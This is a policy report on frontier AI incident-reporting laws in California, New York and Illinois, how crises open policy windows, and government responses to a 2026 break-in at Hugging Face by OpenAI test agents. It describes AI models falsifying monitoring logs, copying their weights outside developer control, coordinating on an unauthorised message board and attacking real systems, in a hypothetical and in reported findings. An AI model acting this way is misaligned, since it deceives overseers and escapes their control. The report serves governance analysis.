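Suppose a company called Cedar earns $2 billion a year and develops and sells models in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers find that a model working on Cedar's own software has falsified the logs used to monitor it and copied part of its weights to an outside server. Cedar wasn't testing for this behaviour. The engineers already have good grounds to believe that the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, but Cedar's safety committee doesn't confirm this until noon on Wednesday.

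| | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March, counting from Monday's discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m., or Saturday 6 March, noon | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
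| Illinois | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |

New York has two possible deadlines because its law joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify which applies. Cedar could argue for Saturday, but a careful lawyer would file on Thursday. Illinois kept only the earlier starting point, so a company there can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

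New York and Illinois require the same basic facts in the report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short description. Cedar won't know much more than that after three days, and both states let it amend the report later. If Cedar misses the deadline, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million in each of the three states. For later violations, the maximum rises to $3 million in New York and Illinois.

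Now suppose that at 3 p.m. on Tuesday the engineers discover that the copied model is interfering with the controls of a water treatment plant and could poison people. All three laws give Cedar until 3 p.m. on Wednesday to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Illinois statute directs this 24-hour report to whichever authority suits the danger, although Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* reads as though it goes to the same two bodies as the ordinary report. One call to the right public safety agency might therefore satisfy all three states, but Cedar should still file the ordinary reports.

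New York and Illinois copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so developers don't have to report most near misses there either. They also copied its gap in enforcement, since only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report.

### What copying has done so far

Procedural requirements have become stricter as each state has adapted the text. New York set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and added an office, a register and higher penalties for repeat violations. Illinois kept the shorter deadline, the register and the higher penalties, restored California's whistleblower protections and added outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the result as a move from transparency to verification.

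A company that operates nationally will probably follow the strictest procedure everywhere. Once Cedar has prepared a report for Illinois, it gains little by waiting another 12 days to send one to California. Californians will also be able to read the redacted audit that Cedar publishes for Illinois. The three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but account for close to 40 percent of the American AI market, according to an estimate by lawmakers reported by PYMNTS.

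But copying California's text also weakened New York's rules on dangerous models. New York's legislature had voted to ban the release of such models and to require adequate safeguards, but the copied text contains neither requirement. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk, so a company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere still faces no such limit.

Illinois also had almost no evidence that the text it copied worked. When its legislators voted in May 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than five months, California had published no incident figures, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. The votes show that the template is politically acceptable, but they aren't evidence that it reduces risk.

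*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why states borrow. It found government committees set up to study AI in 31 states, 18 of which had published reports. The reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be brief and vague. According to the paper, states often set up committees because policymakers lack technical expertise. The reports cover AI in general, from health care to the environment, so they are weak evidence of what legislators think about frontier models. But a legislature whose own experts have written little about severe risks will find it easier to adopt California's definitions than to improve on them.

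AEI's October report on the three states calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. On that view, the spread of uniform disclosure is already a success. Uniform rules also save companies money, since one framework can serve every state. This argument is much less useful for deciding what should come next, because a developer can meet every disclosure requirement while its commitments remain too weak to address the danger.

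So far, copying among states has produced uniform disclosure and better checks on it. It will lead to limits on risk only if one state adopts such a limit first, as Illinois did with audits. New York's bill on minimum standards is the closest candidate. Illinois has also tried to protect its audit requirement. It will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own law only if that rule requires outside audits that are at least as demanding. Congress could still override the state law.

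### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. Varona (2026) reported in Law360 that they were meant to close a "gap" in federal oversight. The recommendations include safety and security standards, ongoing oversight requirements for developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

Binding safety standards would change SB 53 the most, because a developer now complies by following a framework it wrote itself. They would also give California's future registered auditors firmer criteria to check against. Their effect would depend largely on whether they set a required level of safety or only listed subjects that a framework must cover, since SB 53 already has such a list.

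Continuing oversight could fill the gaps between the quarterly summaries of internal-use risks that large developers now send to California.

The three state laws provide very little for emergencies. If Cedar's copied model were interfering with a water plant, the company would have to tell the authorities, and the attorney general could later seek a penalty. None of the laws lets an official order Cedar to shut the model down or stop training its successor. SB 1047 would have filled part of this gap with its shutdown requirement and court orders.

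The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature turns them into a bill. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

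## How advocates and governments prepare for a crisis that opens a policy window

California, New York and Illinois all enacted their frontier AI laws before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so passing them did not require a disaster. But none of these laws limits how much risk a developer may take, and many advocates expect to win such a limit only after a shock, which they often call a "warning shot" or "wake-up call". These advocates and some governments are preparing for one. How useful this preparation is depends partly on whether shocks change policy.

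### Whether disasters change policy

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. These events could also lead interest groups to mobilise, and the groups often fought over how far the issue should spread. After an oil spill, for example, environmental groups may want to debate the safety of the whole industry, while the company would rather discuss only the ship involved.

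An issue can reach the agenda without winning votes. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, tested whether disasters make legislators more willing to regulate. He used 380 votes in the US House of Representatives from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had identified as important. Fifteen came soon after one of five disasters: the toxic waste scandal at Love Canal in New York State, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Kahn compared each representative's votes on these fifteen questions with their votes on other environmental questions in the same year.

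Support for the pro-environment side was 5.4 percentage points lower on votes that followed disasters. Representatives were also 2.1 points more likely to miss those votes; their usual absence rate was 9.8 percent. Some may have wanted to avoid publicly opposing a popular cause.

Kahn attributes the drop in support after a disaster to a change in which bills come to a vote. Over their careers, sponsors of post-disaster bills took the pro-environment side 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 percent for sponsors of ordinary environmental bills. Greener sponsors probably wrote more ambitious bills, which lost moderate votes. When Kahn took the sponsor's record into account, using votes up to 1998, the drop shrank from 3.3 points to less than one, too small to distinguish from chance.

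On 29 November 1979, eight months after Three Mile Island, the House voted 254 to 135 against a six-month moratorium on construction permits for new nuclear plants. The same day, it voted 217 to 161 to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report which reactors complied with certain safety rules. Similarly, California later enacted a reporting duty for frontier AI but not a restriction.

Individual disasters differed widely from this average. Representatives were 15 percentage points more likely to take the pro-environment side on Love Canal bills than on other bills that year, but 27 points less likely on Chernobyl bills. Love Canal led to the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste, on which the Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $30 billion by 2000. Kahn suggests that regulation grew so much after Love Canal because the country had a vast number of contaminated sites,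 many of them abandoned with no owner left to fine. Regulation grew much less for nuclear power, where the government had only a few plants to supervise. Frontier AI has few developers, so by this reasoning even a successful law might create only a small agency.

Representatives who took no money from corporations became more likely to support the post-disaster bills, but support fell steeply as the corporate share of a representative's donations rose.

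These results don't mean that disasters are bad for regulation. Kahn stressed in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a press release from his university, that the disasters had not reduced regulation. The League's list leaves out most near-unanimous votes, such as a 350–10 vote after Three Mile Island to spend $5 million more on training nuclear inspectors, so the study is a poor guide to the modest measures that a disaster can help pass. With only five disasters and fifteen votes, one unusual bill can also move the average.

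Kahn also measured how long attention lasted. Three years after each disaster, the New York Times had almost stopped writing about it. Congressional hearings mentioned Three Mile Island 52 times in 1979 and 1980, but only three times in 1987 and 1988.

Research on local governments is no more conclusive. According to *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, some studies find that disasters strongly shape how cities prepare for the next flood or storm, others find an effect only in combination with other factors, and at least one finds no relationship. Most of this evidence comes from a few cases or from cities in Europe and North America. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, which covers two centuries of Swiss floods, notes that extreme weather has led to new policies in some countries and regions but not in others. It therefore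 examines the media, politics and existing policy at the time of each flood as well as the flood itself.

### Three crises and four factors

In March 2026 Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, published a report on how an AI crisis might break the deadlock over global AI governance. It compares the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and identifies four factors that help to turn a crisis into lasting rules:

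- **Framing.** People have to see the event as a shared danger that calls for exceptional measures, and not as an isolated failure.
- **Authority.** Someone whom others accept as legitimate has to be able to decide quickly.
- **Existing pathways.** Decisions need laws, forums or emergency procedures through which officials can carry them out. Crises speed up the use of these but rarely create them.
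- **Aligned incentives.** Enough powerful groups must want to keep the reform once the emergency is over.

The table below sorts the report's findings by factor.

| | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Experts understood how losses spread from bank to bank | Leaders described a global, untargeted attack | People disputed the virus's origin and distrusted experts |
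| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had technical credibility | The World Health Organization (WHO) could not enforce its advice |
| Existing pathways | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Informal contacts between companies and officials; no international body in charge | WHO emergency procedures, which governments did not follow consistently |
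| Incentives | All major economies faced similar losses | The attack could hit anyone | Countries competed for vaccines and blamed one another |
| Lasting result | Stricter banking rules in the US (the Dodd-Frank Act) and internationally (Basel III) | British reforms, but few international ones | A Pandemic Agreement with important parts missing or non-binding |

COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, so a lack of harm can't explain the weak result. Chatham House argues that disputes over origins and blame kept governments from reaching a common understanding of the threat. The WHO was already weak when the pandemic began, and governments put national interests ahead of their shared interest in controlling the disease.

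Three cases can't establish a general rule, especially when Chatham House chose them knowing how each one ended. The crises differed in scale and in the type of response, so many things besides the four factors could explain the results. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, but a security researcher stopped its spread that evening by buying a domain name. British authorities never had to ask the public for sacrifices, whereas governments asked for them for years during COVID-19.

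The financial crisis also shows that poorer countries may lose out when governments act fast. They suffered from the crash but had little say in the new rules, because richer countries dominated the institutions that wrote them. A country without its own AI experts or a seat in the relevant forum could be in the same position after an AI crisis.

### Draft laws and dormant agreements

Advocates can write a bill before anyone asks for it. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) is a complete draft of the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill provides for permits for advanced AI, monitoring of hardware, changes to civil liability, a new government office and emergency powers. The advocacy group published it with a one-page summary and an explanation of each section, and offered to help congressional offices adapt individual parts. After an incident, a member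 of Congress could, for example, read the summary and have staff extract only the emergency powers.

Drafting also reveals problems that are easy to miss in a general proposal. Congressional staff often asked the center which department would run the new office. NIST was an obvious candidate, but it is not a regulator and did not want to enforce safety rules. The center concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. Finding that out during a crisis could have caused a delay of days or weeks.

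In the United States, there are precedents for turning to old drafts. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gives three:

- In 2008, Congress approved the bank rescue programme TARP within days, largely on the basis of a three-page Treasury proposal written months earlier.
- A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020.
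- Surveillance proposals that had waited for political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

As gabsherm acknowledges, the proposals in all three cases came through relationships inside government. The cases are good evidence that officials use existing drafts in an emergency, but much weaker evidence that they will use one from an advocacy group. They also leave out drafts that nobody used after a crisis, so they can't show how often preparing a draft in advance works.

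Kahn's findings suggest preparing several versions of a bill. If an organisation has only its ideal bill ready, moderates may vote it down, and the organisation would then have to negotiate a weaker one as attention fades. It could instead draft a restriction, a reporting duty and an emergency power separately, so that each can pass without the others.

Governments can also prepare treaties in advance. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, to the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were ready to agree, and informal talks had let countries explore their positions without committing themselves.

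The think tank suggests three requirements for a dormant AI agreement. Governments should settle its scope, main obligations and general approach to enforcement in advance. They should write it in separable parts, so that they can choose the ones that suit the crisis, and include a way to amend it. Existing bodies should monitor or enforce it where possible.

The Kigali case partly supports this, since it shows that a draft can remain useful while governments wait for political agreement, but the agreement did not follow a sudden disaster. The Kigali Amendment also built on a working treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and frontier AI has no equivalent. An AI draft would have to settle basic obligations that countries disagree about, and that disagreement has stalled negotiations so far.

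International organisations could prepare their own procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has arrangements for crises and could extend them to a financial shock caused by AI.

### Emergency powers with preset triggers

A new law may come too late to contain an incident already under way. Chatham House therefore wants governments to prepare emergency powers that would take effect automatically once predefined conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system's operation and contact other governments. Courts would limit these powers, and officials would have to be open about using them.

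Banking provides a model for the automatic part. After the financial crisis, regulators began to score the world's largest banks by their importance to the financial system. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and planning requirements and must hold more capital, so officials don't have to decide during a panic whether the bank is important enough for these measures.

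A British statute with an AI trigger, for example, might let a minister suspend a model for 14 days if the AI Security Institute certifies that a copy of the model is running outside the developer's control and that the developer can't shut it down. The developer could challenge the certificate in court within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The minister would not need to prove that the model was about to cause a catastrophe. Such proof could take much longer than 14 days.

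This invented trigger depends on information that the institute might not have, since it has no legal right to developers' records. An order to suspend the model could stop the developer from running other copies while engineers worked out what had happened, but it would not affect the escaped copy. For this reason, Chatham House wants developers to build technical controls before a crisis. Its proposals include "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it produces certain dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which stop or pause an entire system. Such controls work best on models that run on the developer's own machines.

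### China's emergency response system

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. In February 2025, its new National Emergency Response Plan put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

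The national standards committee TC260 filled in some of the detail. It issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025, after a draft the previous December. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases that Chinese law uses for other emergencies:

1. In prevention and preparedness, a company makes its plans before anything goes wrong.
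2. In monitoring and early warning, it watches its service continuously for signs of trouble. The guidelines recommend automated, real-time checks of what users ask and what the model answers.
3. In response and rescue, it acts quickly to deal with the emergency.
4. In recovery and reconstruction, it also assesses how well it responded.

This gives China an existing pathway, one of Chatham House's four factors, while Western governments are mostly still discussing one for AI. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development are underdeveloped. They recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks like those American and European rules already call for. A developer would decide in advance which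 test result triggers which safeguard, so the frameworks would serve the first two phases.

A plan may also fail in use. The US government's National Response Plan was only months old when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and officials later replaced it as unwieldy. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland objects more generally to plans that expect local responders to carry out orders from the capital. Research on natural disasters has found that responders improvise, and that effective cooperation often emerges from what looks like chaos. An AI incident may be different, since a few companies control the most capable models, but officials would still need engineers at those companies and at the organizations harmed to work out a response among themselves.

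### Exercises, relationships and written plans

In a tabletop exercise, officials and experts talk through an invented crisis as an organiser feeds them new events. In an AI version, the organiser might announce that hospital systems have failed in three countries, then that an AI agent may be responsible, then that its developer denies it. The participants have to decide whom to call, what they may legally order and what to tell the public. If two agencies claim to be in charge, they can settle which one is before a real incident.

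Chatham House, which runs such exercises, also values them as practice in framing a crisis. Its report recommends that governments prepare to investigate incidents together and jointly announce who or what caused them. A joint finding is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda. Britain and the EU, for example, jointly attributed a cyber threat to Russia in December 2024.

Before a crisis, advocates have to build access to legislators as well as prepare proposals. Members of Congress in a hurry take advice from people they already trust, often their own staff. gabsherm therefore recommends spending years getting to know the staff who draft legislation, and circulating short proposals early enough that they come to mind when a problem becomes urgent. Industry has a large head start, with more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists by gabsherm's count. A small advocacy group can't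 match that number, but it can try to get to know the few people who would draft the relevant bill.

Some advocates have put these preparations into a written plan. A memo prepared for an event in early 2026 urged everyone in AI policy to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, named after the last weeks before COVID-19 dominated politics. Its author had asked people in the field what they would do when AI suddenly became the most important issue in the country. Most had no specific answer beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew.

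The memo recommends that every AI organisation write a checklist of specific tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and update it twice a year. Each organisation should then identify what it would wish it had done before the crisis. If a task is to brief a certain committee's staff on the first day, for example, someone has to meet them beforehand. A good plan would also name the person responsible for each task, since otherwise everyone may assume that a colleague is doing it.

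The author published the memo after the July 2026 break-in, having heard from several people that planning inspired by it had been very helpful in their response. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it is second-hand and comes from people who liked the idea enough to use it. The author also didn't describe which tasks they carried out or whether any official acted differently as a result. Being ready to respond is also only a first step towards changing a law.

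According to the memo, acting too soon is risky because an organisation that declares an emergency over a minor incident loses credibility and may damage other groups' credibility too. The memo also predicts that fear of this will make most people start later than they should. By autumn 2026 advocates disagreed about whether the moment had come. Some thought it had because OpenAI had paused training, while others expected at least one bigger shock. It would help advocates to agree in advance on what would trigger the plan, for the same reason that it helps governments.

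### Whether to count on a shock

Waiting for a disaster can replace the work of persuading legislators now. The disaster may never come, or it may be so severe that new laws are of little use. Even a smaller one would harm people whom earlier action might have protected. The three state laws lend some support to this objection to waiting, since none of them required a catastrophe to pass.

People who plan for crises reply that they can also work on ordinary legislation, because a model bill and a good relationship with a committee's staff are useful in either case. This is a fair answer for most of the preparations described here, but it is less convincing for a group with five employees, who can't spend the same week on a tabletop exercise and on a bill that is before a committee. Advocates of stricter rules also have an argument for waiting for a crisis, because none of the state laws limits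 risk. Kahn's results weaken that argument, since the ambitious bills in his study did not become easier to pass after a disaster.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, accepts that external shocks can change politics but thinks most people who hope for one haven't worked out what it would be. He says they propose something politically impossible and, when challenged, answer that its time will come after the wake-up call. He gives several reasons to doubt that answer in *Against Wake-Up Calls*.

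AI could become much more dangerous without a visible warning. Safeguards may stop most small attacks, so the first serious one could come from a determined group and do enormous damage. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses may build up too slowly for any single month to count as a crisis.

People may also fail to connect a disaster with AI. A cyberattack planned with AI can look like the work of a skilled criminal gang, and by the time investigators discover AI's role, legislators may have tightened the rules for power companies and turned to other issues. An engineered pandemic could be worse in this respect, because pathogens spread much faster than information about their origin. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations to invest in identifying AI's role in a disaster while people are still paying attention. Chatham House's joint investigations would serve the same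 purpose.

The shock may also concern the wrong problem. A deepfake that causes a stock market panic could make AI a major political issue without drawing attention to loss of control. If the issue is jobs, legislators will call unions and employers, who may distrust the people now working on frontier AI. Leicht thinks the first shock will matter most, because by the second, parties will have taken positions and passed laws. He recommends building alliances with these groups beforehand, so that people worried about severe risks are still heard whichever issue comes first.

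Planners can meet part of this criticism by being specific. A plan for responding to a cyberattack by an AI agent, for example, can name the evidence needed, the committee responsible and the bill to propose. Anyone can then check whether the plan makes sense, which they can't do with a vague expectation that "something will happen". But specific plans are easier to get wrong, and no small group can prepare for every scenario on Leicht's list. The memo argues that an imperfect plan is still better than none, which is probably true as long as people are willing to abandon it if events turn out differently.

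### When a crisis produces the wrong law

Even a well-timed law may address the wrong problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into it. Birkland finds little in the attacks to justify the move. Emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well, and the more obvious failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration controls. But the CIA and FBI, which had far more influence on preventing attacks, stayed outside the new department, while FEMA was too weak politically to resist being absorbed.

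FEMA then lost its preparedness work to another part of the department, and attention shifted from natural disasters to terrorism. Birkland concludes that this significantly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA in 2006. The reorganisation that legislators made in response to the attacks was not the only cause of the poor response to Katrina, since FEMA had already been in decline and a storm of that size might have overwhelmed any agency.

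An AI crisis could produce similar mistakes. After a wave of attacks with a freely available model, Congress might ban open models without restricting the most capable closed ones. It might also restrict the release of new models but let companies keep training them for internal use, so the public would know less about the most powerful systems. Some people concerned about AI risk would still welcome limits on release, because companies that can't sell their models have less money to train the next ones.

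A narrow trigger limits the damage from a badly designed emergency power. Under the invented British statute, the minister couldn't suspend a model just because it embarrassed the government or a newspaper published an alarming story about it. The two conditions also give a court something definite to check. But a narrow trigger may miss the event that actually happens. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, might not cover a break-in like the one in July 2026. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for weaker powers. Officials might be allowed to demand the developer's logs after a suspected escape, but to suspend the model only after a confirmed one.

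Dickinson and Frazier want any early AI law to include a sunset clause, which sets a date on which all or part of the law expires unless the legislature renews it. Sunset clauses are especially suited to laws written in a crisis, because legislators know so little when they vote. To keep an emergency power, its supporters would have to show a few years later that officials had needed it and used it properly.

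An expiry clause can also end a good law. By Kahn's measure, newspapers had almost stopped covering each disaster after three years. If a law passed after an AI incident expired at that point, its supporters would have to win the vote again without public attention, against companies that still had strong reasons to follow the subject. Legislators could therefore set different expiry rules for different parts of a crisis law. The power to suspend a model, which officials could abuse, might expire after two years. The duty to report incidents could stay in force until the legislature repealed it, because it costs companies little and provides evidence for deciding whether to renew the parts that expire.

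## What governments did after AI agents broke into real systems, July to December 2026

Advocates and officials had a chance to use such preparations in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The break-in met most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, since it was sudden, harmed an identifiable victim and suggested that worse could follow. By 3 December, 140 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, several authorities had opened inquiries and six companies had signed an accord with President Trump. But Congress, the EU and Britain had passed no new frontier AI laws in response.

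### Who disclosed what

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an intrusion earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models. It told law enforcement about the attack. It did not know whose model the system had used.

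Five days later, OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own internal tests of two models' hacking skills, which it had run with some safeguards switched off. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. According to KQED, Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI made the connection.

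The victim therefore told the public before the developer did. Incident-reporting laws depend on the developer noticing what its model has done. California's 15-day limit, for example, starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report.

Hugging Face also found that commercial frontier models were little help in investigating the attack. Their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the company's requests, so its staff used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines. A hastily passed ban on open models might have prevented them from using it.

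Within days, Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the Reuters report and adds that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month.

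Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted OpenAI to explain more about the break-in. OpenAI promised a technical report. On 29 July it said that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, would assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and the two groups published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

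METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI had limited the outside investigators to an 18-day period ending on 13 July. At its request, they also agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had not covered "OpenAI's organizational failures". A regulator would need that information to decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

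### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

Of the three state frontier AI laws, only California's SB 53 had a reporting duty in force. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

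Arnold and Llerena had reached a more cautious conclusion in July. Three of the law's four categories require deaths, injuries or massive damage, and the incident caused none of these. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, except in tests designed to provoke the deception. That exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills. The category's other two conditions, deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk, were harder to establish. Nobody outside OpenAI knew at the time whether the agents had hidden their actions, and a break-in with limited financial damage is far from a catastrophe.

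Sixteen days after OES gave its answer, METR's report supplied one of the missing facts, that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The falsified logs make the case for deception much stronger but do not settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, so the state might have given the same answer even with the report.

Under the law's definition, a developer therefore has to report an incident only once it knows the results of an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of loss of control or model theft even if nobody is harmed, and of incidents that reveal unexpected capabilities or failed safeguards. They would also let officials revise the list of reportable incidents and investigate them, since existing laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. Companies might object to reporting many minor events, so Arnold and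 Llerena would allow periodic reports for most incidents and reserve urgent ones for the most serious.

State senator Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That is plausible, because the vetoed bill treated some autonomous behaviour by a model as a reportable incident. But the behaviour had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised a similar objection. The bill's annual audits, which would have started in January 2026, might have made more difference because they didn't depend on an incident happening first. Still, one audit a year might have missed the problem.

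### What the letters and companies asked for

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatories according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included chief executives and chief scientists, and their number soon passed 1,200.

AI leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Such a tool might, for example, let one government verify that data centres in another country were keeping to an agreed limit on training. According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, they argued that society may need time to deal with new risks, but that competition discourages each company and country from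 slowing down alone.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that, unlike the 2023 letter, this one doesn't ask anyone to stop training. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, likewise describes it as a request to prepare for future coordination. The letter asks for less than the 2023 one did, which may be why so many senior employees could sign it, but it is addressed to a government that could act on it. It leaves open which models an agreement would cover, who would verify it and what would happen to a country that broke it.

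The letter asked for a way to slow all the leading developers together. The US government had already slowed individual companies by other means. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The national rules would require an act of Congress. OpenAI's interest in federal rules predates the break-in. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the company's blueprint for a federal framework to 2 June, six weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. The request to California was a bigger change of position,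 since OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and argued that frontier AI should be left to the federal government.

On 4 September Wiener, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores and Illinois state representative Daniel Didech called on the companies to negotiate a voluntary Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that third parties can verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). They described the agents' behaviour as a "warning shot to us all" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They said the framework would not replace action by governments, but they expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act. Each of their legislatures had already passed a frontier AI law.

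Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. The news agency ANI (2026) summarises its three steps as placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

International cooperation requires governments. Coordination within the industry may require them too, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. By late October, plaintiffs had sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to pace development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A statute that permitted or required such coordination could remove much of the legal risk.

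### The official inquiries

Most of the first responses used powers officials already had. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI break-in. Members of Congress demanded records from the company, "to little avail," according to Mission Local. In late August, the EU's AI Office sent developers formal requests for information.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). The break-in therefore can't have prompted the inquiry unless the FTC learned of it before the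 public did, though it may have widened the inquiry or made it more urgent.

A few days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, the force's four leaders include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Ferguson therefore heads an agency investigating AI companies while helping to lead a body that has to consult them on policy. He could use evidence from the investigation to inform policy, but the companies also gain another way to reach the person in charge of investigating them.

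On 25 September the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could become one of the pathways that Chatham House recommends setting up before a crisis. It places no duty on developers and is much less than the effort requested in "Pacing the Frontier", though governments would probably need regular contact before they could agree on how to verify anything.

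### A federal testing framework without public terms

The White House had also planned, before the break-in, to examine frontier models voluntarily submitted by companies under Executive Order 14409 of June. On 4 August the administration reviewed the resulting framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration did not intend to publish it.

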